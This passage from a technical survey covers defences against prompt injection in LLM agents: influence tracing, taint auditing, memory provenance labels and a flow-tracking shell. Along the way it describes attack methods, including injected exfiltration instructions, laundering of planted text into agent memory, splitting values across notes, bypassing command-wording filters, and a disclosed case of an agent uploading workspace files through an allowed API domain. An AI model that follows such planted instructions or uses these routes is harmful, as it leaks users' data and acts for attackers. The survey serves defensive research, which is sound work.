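Each sᵢ is the model's sensitivity to changes in one direction. If every sᵢ is near zero, so is the score. Štorek and colleagues proved, and checked with the proof assistant Lean, that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero.

This guarantee applies only to small changes to the text the model received, and it assumes that the model responds smoothly to them. Removing an email is a large change, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent would have acted the same way without it. The program also estimates the sensitivities by random sampling, because calculating them exactly is too slow.

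A high score doesn't prove that anything is wrong. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the email should influence the result. Štorek and colleagues therefore give another language model the user's request, the proposed action and the one to three most influential passages, and that model allows or denies the action. On the prompt injection benchmarks AgentDojo and MSB, the small model Qwen 3 8B did as well with three passages as GPT-5.5 did with the whole log, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

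They also compared GIF with the attention scores from RTBAS, leaving out the masking. Both methods ranked input tokens by influence, and the test counted how many of the top 50 belonged to an injection or to private data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over six models, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Benchmark | GIF | RTBAS attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
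| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy leaks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The test used the benchmarks' own records of which tokens were injected or private. A deployed system has no such records, so these figures measure the quality of the ranking, not the final decision.

GIF can also reveal attacks that a benchmark counts as failures. In one AgentDojo case, the agent read an injected instruction to send the contents of a particular email to an attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark recorded no successful attack. GIF traced 31% of the influence on the recipient's address to the injection.

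The calculation needs access to a model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer. A small open model may work in place of the agent's own. When Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse the behaviour of one with 120 billion, their measure of detection accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Unlike the two earlier methods, GIF doesn't hide low-ranked passages from the agent. If GIF ranks an injection too low, the model that reviews the agent's action never sees the injection and may allow the action.

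### NeuroTaint: auditing the log

In April 2026, Cai and colleagues presented NeuroTaint, which looks for influence after a run has finished. It builds a provenance graph from the agent's log. Each node is a tool call, and the links show where its data may have come from. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to list the sources that could have reached it, and applies up to two tests.

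The similarity test looks for the source's content in the call's arguments. It starts with the checks that take the least computation, which search for a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text and for shared strings of characters. It then compares the two texts' vectors for similar meaning, as a retrieval store does. Because an injection may be one paragraph on a long web page, it also compares smaller pieces of the page with the arguments.

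If the similarity test finds nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It gives a language model the agent's history and a second copy in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the suspect source. The model predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to check this prediction.

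Cai and colleagues illustrate the design with three cases:

- **Paraphrase.** When GPT-Researcher reworded material from a web page in its memo, the similarity test linked the two by their meaning.
- **Changed choice of tool.** An agent normally used search results to run code. A poisoned result, posing as a compliance rule, made it send the results to an outside server instead. The counterfactual test showed that the agent would not have done so without the poisoned result.
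- **Reuse in a later session.** When an agent used a saved financial forecast in a later session, NeuroTaint could connect the two sessions because it had stored the forecast's label with the note.

### TaintBench and the comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labelled flows from source to sink, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influences a sink in only half of the scenarios, though many of the others also contain both a source and a sink.

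They summarise each detector's performance with an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
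| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES scored lower than a detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would, which is 0.667. This is weak evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent, because Cai and colleagues designed both the benchmark and NeuroTaint around the same kinds of flow, and they scored FIDES as a detector of known paths between tools. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

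FIDES is a preventive control that checks a call before the program runs it, whereas NeuroTaint audits the log after the email has been sent. FIDES can stop an injection that changes the choice of tool without detecting the influence, because its policy can block the call based on the context's label alone. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which test only whether the agent did something unsafe. On the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and FIDES 0.993, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu.

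Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that had become hard to recognise, mostly through repeated rewording. In the other three, the source affected the decision without leaving clear traces in the call. Most of the false alarms were outputs on the same topic as an untrusted source, or outputs the model could have written from general knowledge.

The counterfactual test removes one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of redundant sources. If two emails contain the same instruction, the agent might still follow it when either email is removed. The test could then wrongly indicate that neither email influenced the output.

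Results also depend on the agent's model. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 in the main test, which used GPT-4.1 mini, to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. This was partly because the stronger model refused some attacks before they reached a sink, so there was no flow to detect.

Auditing takes only about a quarter of a second per run. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a missed flow can leave an investigator unable to find the cause of an incident.

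### Finding tainted paths in source code

Static analysis tools such as CodeQL read source code before the program runs and report whether data from a source could reach a sink. For each function, they need a summary of which inputs affect its result. A call to a language model has no such summary, because no code describes what the model does with its prompt. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that existing tools never mark the model's output as a source, so they lose track of any data that passes through the model.

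Xu and colleagues examined what survives such a call. Developers usually write a prompt as a template with placeholders, which the program fills in with text such as a customer's message. The researchers took prompts from Python programs on GitHub, filled the placeholders with plausible values and ran them. They then had three language models compare 8,119 placeholder values with the resulting outputs, using five levels of preservation:

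| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | The phrase "GDP of France" reappears in the answer |
| The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | A 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary |
| A single signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| Nothing | The output shows no trace of the placeholder |

About 93% of the placeholders left some trace in the output, and 7% left none.

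Treating every output as tainted causes false alarms, because the output often doesn't reach a dangerous function. A program might only display the model's answer, while a database query elsewhere in the same file uses other data. Xu and colleagues took 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous function from 62 files. Human reviewers decided that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could reach the function in 110 of the pairs. Treating every output as tainted therefore produced 243 false alarms, more than two for every real flow.

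Their own method, PRISM (unrelated to Anderson's PrISM proxy), first rules out placeholders that leave no trace in the output. For the rest, a language model follows the code from the output to the dangerous function.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 0.312 | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 about the whole path at once | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.500 |
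| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 tracing the code | 0.725 | 0.936 | 0.817 |

PRISM missed seven real flows and raised 39 false alarms. Only 26 of the 243 harmless pairs had a placeholder labelled "ignored", so tracing the code must account for most of the reduction in false alarms.

How often placeholders could reach a dangerous function varied widely with the form of the output. They could in seven of eight pairs where they shaped shell commands, in 52 of 61 where they shaped program code, and in none of the 11 where the model had summarised them. In a small test on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, PRISM flagged every vulnerable version of the code and cleared every fixed one.

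If PRISM wrongly rules out a placeholder, the developer may release a vulnerable program. The labels came from ordinary values, but a model that ignores a harmless customer message may not ignore a malicious one. Of the 30 pairs whose placeholder was labeled "ignored", reviewers judged that an attacker could exploit four.

### Relaxing a label on the strength of an estimate

Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use a method like Siddiqui and colleagues' to relax its labels. The email assistant could then add the deadline to the calendar even though an outsider's message was in the search results. The new label is correct because the model writes its answer again without that message. This takes extra model calls and sometimes makes the answer worse.

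A system can avoid rewriting the original answer by keeping it and relaxing its label, but the label may be wrong. NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 flows on TaintBench, which may be acceptable in an audit. A system that blocked tainted calls with the same miss rate would let through about one in 15.

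## Preserving labels in an agent's long-term memory

An agent with long-term memory can act on text it read weeks earlier. If a stranger wrote that text, the program can detect the danger only if the label has stayed attached to the agent's notes in every session since.

### The life of a memory

Suppose an email assistant reads a message that gives a new bank account for a supplier. In a typical memory system, the account number goes through four stages:

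1. Writing: when the session ends, a language model decides what is worth keeping and saves a note with the new account number.
2. Merging: from time to time, the system combines notes on the same subject, and the newest value usually replaces older ones.
3. Retrieval: when the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier, the system finds the note and puts it in the context window.
4. Expiry: the system deletes notes that have passed a time limit or no longer fit in the available space.

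Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, reduce this cycle to two operations. If Mₜ₋₁ is the content of memory before session t and xₜ is the user's request, the system first retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

and adds it to the context. Afterwards it updates the memory from τₜ, the record of the session:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

The update U may extract facts, rewrite old notes or link notes together. What comes back in a later session can therefore differ a great deal from what the agent first read. Five open-source systems show the range:

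| System | What it stores | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note for each session, linked to related notes | Matching notes and their neighbours |
| Graphiti | The session's text, and a graph of facts extracted from it | Facts from the graph |
| Letta | A small core memory, past conversations and an archive | The core memory every time, plus search results |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted by a language model | Matching facts |
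| Memora | Facts linked to the sessions they came from | Matching facts and the linked sessions |

FIDES erases its labels when a run ends, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage*. The assistant may save the account number to memory while its context is untrusted, but the next session begins with a trusted context, and the note enters it without a label. If the program treats memory as trusted, the integrity rule will now allow a payment that it would have blocked in the first session.

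Saving the label with the note solves the simplest case, as NeuroTaint did when it linked a stored forecast to a later report. The label must also carry over to any new notes the agent writes from old ones.

### Provenance laundering

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent's summary can keep an instruction but lose the fact that a stranger wrote it, which they call memory provenance laundering. In their example, an agent reads a web page with an instruction to resume a particular workflow whenever someone sets up a monitor. The model that writes the agent's notes records this as the user's own workflow. In a later session, the agent finds the note and runs the workflow because the user appears to have chosen it.

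The summary may also drop any suspicious wording. The note is then an ordinary sentence in the agent's own style, and a content filter has nothing to detect.

Xu and colleagues tested six small open models as note-writers, using a prompt that asked for helpful notes but did not ask the models to keep track of sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 96–100% of the malicious cases produced a note that presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. With notes written by Qwen2.5-3B, the laundering rate was 99%, but only 8% of cases ended in an unauthorised action. An agent's memory can therefore be full of mislabelled notes even when the attack success rate is low, and a different request or model might act on them.

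*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three laundering channels, the first of which is summaries. In the second, a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, and the program gives the text the tool's label. In the third, an attacker plants the same claim in several places so that the copies appear to confirm one another.

### How planted text persists and spreads

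MemoryDojo measures what happens to a planted instruction after the session in which the agent reads it. Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session has a fresh context window, but the agent's memory and any changes to the simulated mailbox or bank account carry over. The researchers added an attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks.

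In 93 of the sequences, all tasks belong to one setting, such as banking. Another 31 mix the four settings, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

The next table gives results for the single-setting sequences, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The researchers first used simple attack texts, then had another model revise them for each memory system, using feedback from a separate simulated environment.

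| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved simple planted text | Later tasks in which a simple attack succeeded | Later tasks in which a revised attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti saved some form of the simple planted text in 98% of runs but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. It stores a session's full text but returns only extracted facts, which may leave out the instruction. Mem0 more often lost the text at the writing stage, where its model reduces a session to a few facts. Neither system was designed to stop attacks in this way. The revised texts got through more often in both.

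Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence from propagation. A planted instruction persists if a later session retrieves a note from the session in which the instruction arrived. It propagates if the agent writes it into new or existing notes, which can happen when the agent retrieves the instruction, follows it, and then saves a record of what it did.

The planted text propagated in all five systems. Among sessions that retrieved planted text, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one of these later copies with the simple texts, and 37% to 63% did with the revised texts. Deleting or labelling only the original note would leave the copies in place. The copies may also make the instruction more convincing, because the agent sees a record of having followed it before.

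Planted text also returned to the context through links between notes. In one Memora run, the search returned only harmless facts, but one of them was linked to the session that contained the attacker's text. Memora supplied that session too. A program that checked labels only on the search results would have missed the attacker's text.

A long harmless history weakened the attacks because the planted text had more competition. After the 50 extra conversations, attacks succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. But each run included many tasks, so with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of these runs.

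No one has yet used MemoryDojo to test defences. Its results also depend on the agent's model. The revised attacks on Letta succeeded in 46% of later tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna but 5% with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Fixing authority when a memory is written

Louck's design, TMA-NM, gives each memory a permanent origin. A monitor outside the model sets the origin from the channel through which the text arrived, and ignores anything the text says about itself. The origin determines what the memory may do:

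| Origin | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Support a consequential action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform an answer |
| Outside content | Nothing, as far as actions are concerned |

A note that the agent derives from outside content inherits the outside label, however the agent words the note. Similarly, if a trusted tool receives untrusted arguments, the monitor labels the tool's output untrusted without trying to work out how the tool used them.

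Before a consequential action, the program finds the value that matters most, such as the account to be paid. If that value came from untrusted memories, the program requires an endorsement before allowing the action. Either at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and its bank, must confirm the value, or the user must authorise the action. The user's authorisation works once and covers only that tool, value and amount. Planting ten copies of a claim doesn't help an attacker, because none of the copies comes from a trusted source.

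Louck analysed the design with a model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach. In a model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, the rule held in all 3,270 reachable states. For defences that judge a memory by its content or by a record of its ancestry that paraphrasing can erase, the checker found that an agent could reach an unauthorised action by saving untrusted text, paraphrasing it and acting on it. Louck also checked that no single step can break the rule, and argued by hand that this extends the result to any number of memories and sessions.

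Tests on eight models compared TMA-NM with simple versions of other kinds of defence:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing ancestry | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The single-session version represents systems such as FIDES and CaMeL. It assumes that memory is clean, so it could not have done better than no defence. TMA-NM's zeros similarly follow from its rule. Its results on legitimate actions are more informative. It allowed every such action that trusted sources had confirmed, and always required the user's authorisation when only an outside source supported the action.

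Keeping labels outside the memory text also worked with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of runs without a defense and in none with TMA-NM. TMA-NM allowed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions as the undefended agent.

Confirming sources need to be independent because one compromised supplier may control several of them. In a small test, two compromised sources with the same owner got attacks past a simple count of confirmations 67% of the time. None of these attacks succeeded when the monitor counted sources with the same owner as one. Two compromised sources with different owners still got past the two-source rule 67% of the time, but requiring a third source stopped those attacks.

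### Tracing a memory's ancestors

MemLineage records which older entries each new memory came from. It has two parts, one to protect the labels from tampering and one to carry them forward to new memories.

Whoever writes an entry signs it with a private cryptographic key. The signature covers the text, the trust label and the list of parent entries, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. The system also adds every entry to a log that nobody can rewrite without detection, and deleting an entry leaves a marker in the log.

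A signature proves who wrote an entry but not where the writer got the information. An agent that summarises a malicious web page signs the summary with its own valid key. Ouyang and Hou therefore record a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for each parent p of a new entry c, which estimates how strongly p influenced c. If u is an entry's level of distrust, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, then

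u(c) = max { u(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

where τ is a threshold set by the operator. The new entry takes the label of its least trusted parent, as in Denning's join, but ignores parents with a weight of τ or less. Ouyang and Hou proved that an untrusted label passes all the way down a chain of notes as long as every link is above the threshold.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give 1 to everything that was in the context when the agent wrote the note. This never misses a recorded parent, but it taints too many notes. A second language model can instead estimate each weight, but it may underestimate one. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, an outside document passes its label to the note if its weight is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2.

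Long chains make this more likely. Suppose the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting:

| Rewriting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The fifth note loses the untrusted label at a threshold of 0.3. By default, MemLineage labels an entry trusted if no parent's weight is above the threshold, so an attacker who can keep the weights low can get an untrusted memory labeled trusted. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, but it also blocks such actions when they are based on a reminder the user dictated directly.

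In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and the full system stopped all three. The tests used the simplest weights and a fixed sequence of events, so they confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how well a language model would estimate the weights.

The program that checks actions can look at each argument separately. If an outside note supplied the recipient of a payment and a trusted bill names a different one, the program can substitute the recipient on the bill and let the payment go ahead. In a simulation of 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that blocked any action in a tainted context allowed none of them. Checking and repairing individual arguments allowed nine to be completed and still rejected all 13 of the attacker's values.

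Repairing a bad tool call requires a trusted source for the correct value. In a test on six AgentDojo banking cases with a deliberately gullible agent, every attack succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when MemLineage only refused bad calls, and four when it could repair them. But the benchmark's records supplied the trusted values, and a real deployment would need something like the bank's invoice system.

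Louck argues that a stricter default does not fix designs based on ancestry. In a test of a simplified version, treating uncertain ancestry as untrusted cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate action with uncertain ancestry. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, because the recorded parent really was trusted. The test used Louck's own simplified version, not the MemLineage software, which separately checks which sources may supply each argument.

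### Matching a memory's provenance to the action

Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) stores each memory's source and trust level in fields that the model cannot edit. The model can write "confirmed by the user" in a note, but PPMF ignores that claim unless the user interface recorded a confirmation.

PPMF ranks trust in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Riskier tool calls require more trust:

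| Tool call | Lowest trust level allowed |
|---|---|
| Search or read | External |
| Open a saved workflow | User history |
| Send, delete, pay or change a password | User-confirmed |

Each claim in a merged memory takes the lowest trust level among the sources that support it, so a single note can contain both a trusted delivery address and an untrusted account number.

The program also has to work out which memories support a proposed call. It looks for memories that refer to the same account, address or file as the call. If the match is unclear, it uses the lowest trust level of everything retrieved. A confirmed memory about one supplier therefore can't authorise a payment to another.

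In a test with 30 attacks and 12 legitimate requests, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorised actions in 93% of attacks. A content filter reduced this to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate requests. PPMF blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate request. However, every legitimate request came with a recorded confirmation, so the result doesn't show how often PPMF would interrupt a real user.

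Putting the provenance in the note's text, without a check outside the model, did not reduce the attack success rate. With notes written by Qwen2.5-3B, attacks succeeded 97% of the time when the text included provenance and 87% of the time with ordinary notes. With Llama 3 8B, they succeeded every time under both conditions. Filtering the notes by source after an ordinary summary did not help, because the summary had already omitted the source.

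PPMF depends on accurate records. In tests with 20% of the provenance missing, it still blocked all the attacks but allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. About 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged, and about 11% succeeded when 10% of risky calls were mislabelled as less risky.

### Attacks that the designs leave out

Each design has a different boundary:

| Design | What it does not cover |
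|---|---|
| TMA-NM | Planted text that biases an answer without causing an action; memory shared between agents; too many compromised trusted sources; a value that the model pieces together from several fragments |
| MemLineage | Parents that nobody recorded or that received too low a weight; a compromised host program or model; injections that act before anything enters memory; leaks of private memories |
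| PPMF | Forged or wrong metadata; a user tricked into giving a real confirmation; memory shared between users or agents; several low-risk actions that together cause harm |

Rules about payments or emails don't cover answers, which leaves a gap in everyday use. An assistant might recommend a hotel because a planted note praises it. Louck's design can show the note's origin with the answer but doesn't withhold the answer.

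TMA-NM has to identify which memory supplied the account number in a payment. This is easy if the number appears whole in one note, but an attacker could split it across several notes for the model to assemble. Trackers that work within a single session have the same problem.

### Six models with the same memory

The three designs stop most of the attacks their authors tried, but those tests say little about the cost to users. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured both on six current models. The experiment simulates 60 sessions with an office assistant that keeps details of twenty invented companies, such as payout accounts and billing contacts. Each run contains:

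- 20 details that the user states directly
- 15 genuine details that the assistant can learn only from outsiders, for example when a supplier sends an email
- 30 items that an attacker has planted in documents, each with a related request 1 to 40 sessions later
- 135 user requests, some to act, such as paying an invoice, and some only to prepare a draft

Motwani ran the simulation five times with different random choices, which gave 150 planted items per model. A third of the items are instructions for the assistant to copy material to an outside address, a third contradict something the user said, and the rest add a detail the user never gave.

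Each model worked under three conditions. With no defence, notes carry no source. In the "labels" condition, the model sees whether each note is trusted and where it came from, but the program doesn't enforce anything. In the "enforced" condition, the program also applies these rules:

- It never merges trusted notes with untrusted ones.
- A value from the user outranks any other.
- An untrusted note can't start an action.
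- If an action would use an untrusted value, the program shows the user the value and its source and asks for confirmation. A confirmed value then counts as the user's own statement.

The simulated user always approved correct values and approved planted ones 10% of the time. The table shows how many planted items entered memory and how many later caused a wrong action:

| Model | Saved in memory | Succeeded with no defence | Succeeded with labels | Succeeded with enforcement |
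|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models came from what they chose to save. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five rarely saved blunt instructions but more often saved planted text worded as plain statements of fact. Caution also excluded correct information, as GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight outside documents that gave a company's real payout account.

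Labels worked well when the model had a trusted alternative. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when they had only untrusted notes and the request called for an action. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used an untrusted note in 566 cases, while Terra used one in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

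Whether a visible label works depends on the model, which helps explain why Xu and colleagues found provenance in the text useless with small open models. An update could also change a model's behaviour. Enforcement removes that dependence. With Llama, 5% of items still succeeded, all through confirmations that the simulated user wrongly approved. The figure rose to 15% when the user approved half of the planted values and fell to zero when the user approved none. Real users may also approve carelessly when an agent asks too often.

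The planted texts were short, fixed templates that did not adapt to the defence, so the figures for no defence and for labels are lower bounds. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, but a cleverly worded document could still persuade a person to approve a bad value.

### One question for each outside fact

To measure the cost, Motwani repeated the runs without any planted items. The next table shows the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user, and what happened to the rest under enforcement:

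| Model | No defence | Labels | Enforced | Correct after a confirmation | Model asked the user | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
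| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani built the workload. Each run had 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each one required an exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. The program then stored the value as the user's own, so it never had to ask again. With 105 requests in the calculation,

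15 / 105 ≈ 14%,

which leaves 86%. The cost therefore depends on how many different outside facts an agent needs, not on how many requests it handles. An assistant that pays the same supplier every month would ask about the account once.

The model affects only whether the user is asked to supply a value or confirm one. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku responded to the untrusted label by asking the user for the value. Llama tried to use the untrusted value, so the program asked the user to confirm it, about 10 times per 100 requests. Confirming is probably easier for the user, who can see the value instead of having to look it up, but the user might approve a planted value.

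These figures assume an ideal user who always knows the right answer and gives it immediately. A real user asked for a supplier's account number might copy it from the same email the assistant had distrusted. The simulated facts also never changed, and every one was eventually needed, so the 14% is specific to this synthetic workload. The program looked up notes by exact topic, whereas most memory systems search by similarity and may retrieve the wrong notes.

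### Merging trusted and untrusted notes

Merging led the more careful models to complete fewer requests with labels alone than with enforcement. Gemini, for example, completed 70% without involving the user with labels alone and 86% with enforcement.

Suppose Gemini has an untrusted note with a supplier's account number. When the user asks for a payment, Gemini declines to use the note, so the user supplies the number. In the labels condition, the next merge combines the user's answer with the untrusted note. The join makes the result untrusted, so Gemini asks for the same number next time. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user in this condition, 80 concerned a detail the user had already given. The counts were 55 of 130 for Sonnet and 54 of 129 for Haiku.

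Under enforcement, the program stores trusted and untrusted notes separately, so the user's answer stays trusted. Llama showed the opposite pattern, completing 93% under labels and 86% under enforcement, because under labels it used untrusted values without asking and nothing stopped it.

Merging also made attacks more damaging. When the program merged a planted account number with the one the user had given, it kept the newer value and discarded the trusted note. Motwani thinks this probably explains some of the attacks that succeeded despite visible labels, but did not trace each case. Zhan and colleagues, whom Motwani cites, found that giving each merged memory the most restrictive label of its sources cut task success to about 5%. That label is correct for a merged note, so the remedy is to keep notes with different labels separate.

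### Expiry and repair

Untrusted notes in Motwani's experiment expired after 20 sessions. This limited how long a planted item could stay in memory before a request triggered it, but it also deleted legitimate facts. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lost no details without a defence and between 1% and 4% under enforcement. Confirmed facts did not expire, so Llama, which had the most confirmations, lost fewer details under enforcement than with labels alone.

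Memory systems also discard trusted notes to save space. Spencer tested one system that keeps its memory within a fixed size, and its recall of facts from the earliest period fell from 96% after three weeks to 72% after nine. If the user's statement is lost while an untrusted note on the same subject remains, the agent again has no trusted note to prefer.

Repair means removing the effects of a malicious document after someone discovers it. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without labels, 67–93% of the planted items each model had saved were still in memory, because the agent's notes did not say which document they came from. The rest had already been overwritten. With labels, none remained, because each note listed its sources and each merged note kept the sources of all its parents.

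The experiment did not count the legitimate memories deleted along with the planted ones. Its labels apply to a whole session, so a supplier's real account number would also be deleted if the agent had saved it after reading a planted document in that session. In MemSecBench, a benchmark that Motwani cites, repair often removed harmless memories along with the malicious one. Recording each note's parents, as MemLineage does, could reduce this loss, but a planted note would remain if a parent were missing from its record.

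## Following labels through shell commands and files

Agents also keep text in ordinary files, which they often handle through a shell, a command line for running other programs. The shell tool takes a single string, such as `pdftotext paper.pdf`, but one call may start many programs, open thousands of files and contact several servers. The developer of an email tool can describe in advance what it reads and sends, but nobody can do this for a shell.

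### What the text of a command leaves out

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked a command's wording instead of its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files. `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, and a build command may load a malicious package that reads the user's login keys.

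A taint tracker that checks only tool calls can miss the same effects. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on 190 short coding sessions, based on 38 rules from real projects, such as "run the tests before committing". FIDES and two other defences that work at the level of tool calls detected 34–40% of violations. They handled almost no cases correctly when a harmless-looking script or command hid the forbidden step. ActPlane detected 77% of violations. It tracks labels in the operating system's kernel, where it can observe programs that other programs start. Most of the rules concern good working practice, so the test measures what each defence can observe more than how well it resists attackers.

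A command can also move data that the model never sees. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with three commands:

1. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site.
2. It copies a confidential list of servers over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is safe. The model has not read the server list, so its context would still be labeled public. To block the second upload, the program has to label the file itself and update that label when the agent makes the copy.

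### Why a fixed sandbox is not enough

Many coding agents run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits. By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands read most of the computer, write only in the working directory, and connect only to approved domains. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

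These limits depend on where a command reads, writes or connects, not on what it has already read. A request to github.com may be harmless before the command opens a confidential file but could leak the file's contents afterwards, and a fixed list has to allow or block the request in both cases. According to the sandbox's documentation, data can leak through broad domains such as github.com, and the built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

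In a case that an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any request to its API that doesn't carry the session's own token. This closes that route, but files could still leave through any other approved domain that accepts uploads.

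### How Flowsh tracks a command

Flowsh is a shell for agents that applies the same two rules as FIDES. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, presented it in November. Most of them were at Microsoft or the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and several had worked on FIDES. Instead of trying to predict what a command will do, Flowsh runs it and monitors its effects:

1. **Start.** The agent supplies the command and the label of its context. Flowsh starts the command in a new sandbox, where files and a network proxy are its only connections to the outside.
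2. **File reads.** A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command or any program it starts opens for reading. Flowsh adds these files' labels to the command's label.
3. **Network traffic.** The proxy identifies each server that the command contacts. Flowsh adds the server's label before any data arrives, and checks each request before sending it.
4. **File changes.** The command writes to a temporary layer over the real filesystem. It can read its own changes, but other programs on the computer can't.
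5. **Final check.** When the command ends, Flowsh compares its label with the policy for each file it changed. It then applies the changes or asks the user.
6. **Result.** Flowsh gives the command's final label to its printed output and to the files it changed.

If command c opens files f₁ to fₘ and contacts servers e₁ to eₙ, its final label is

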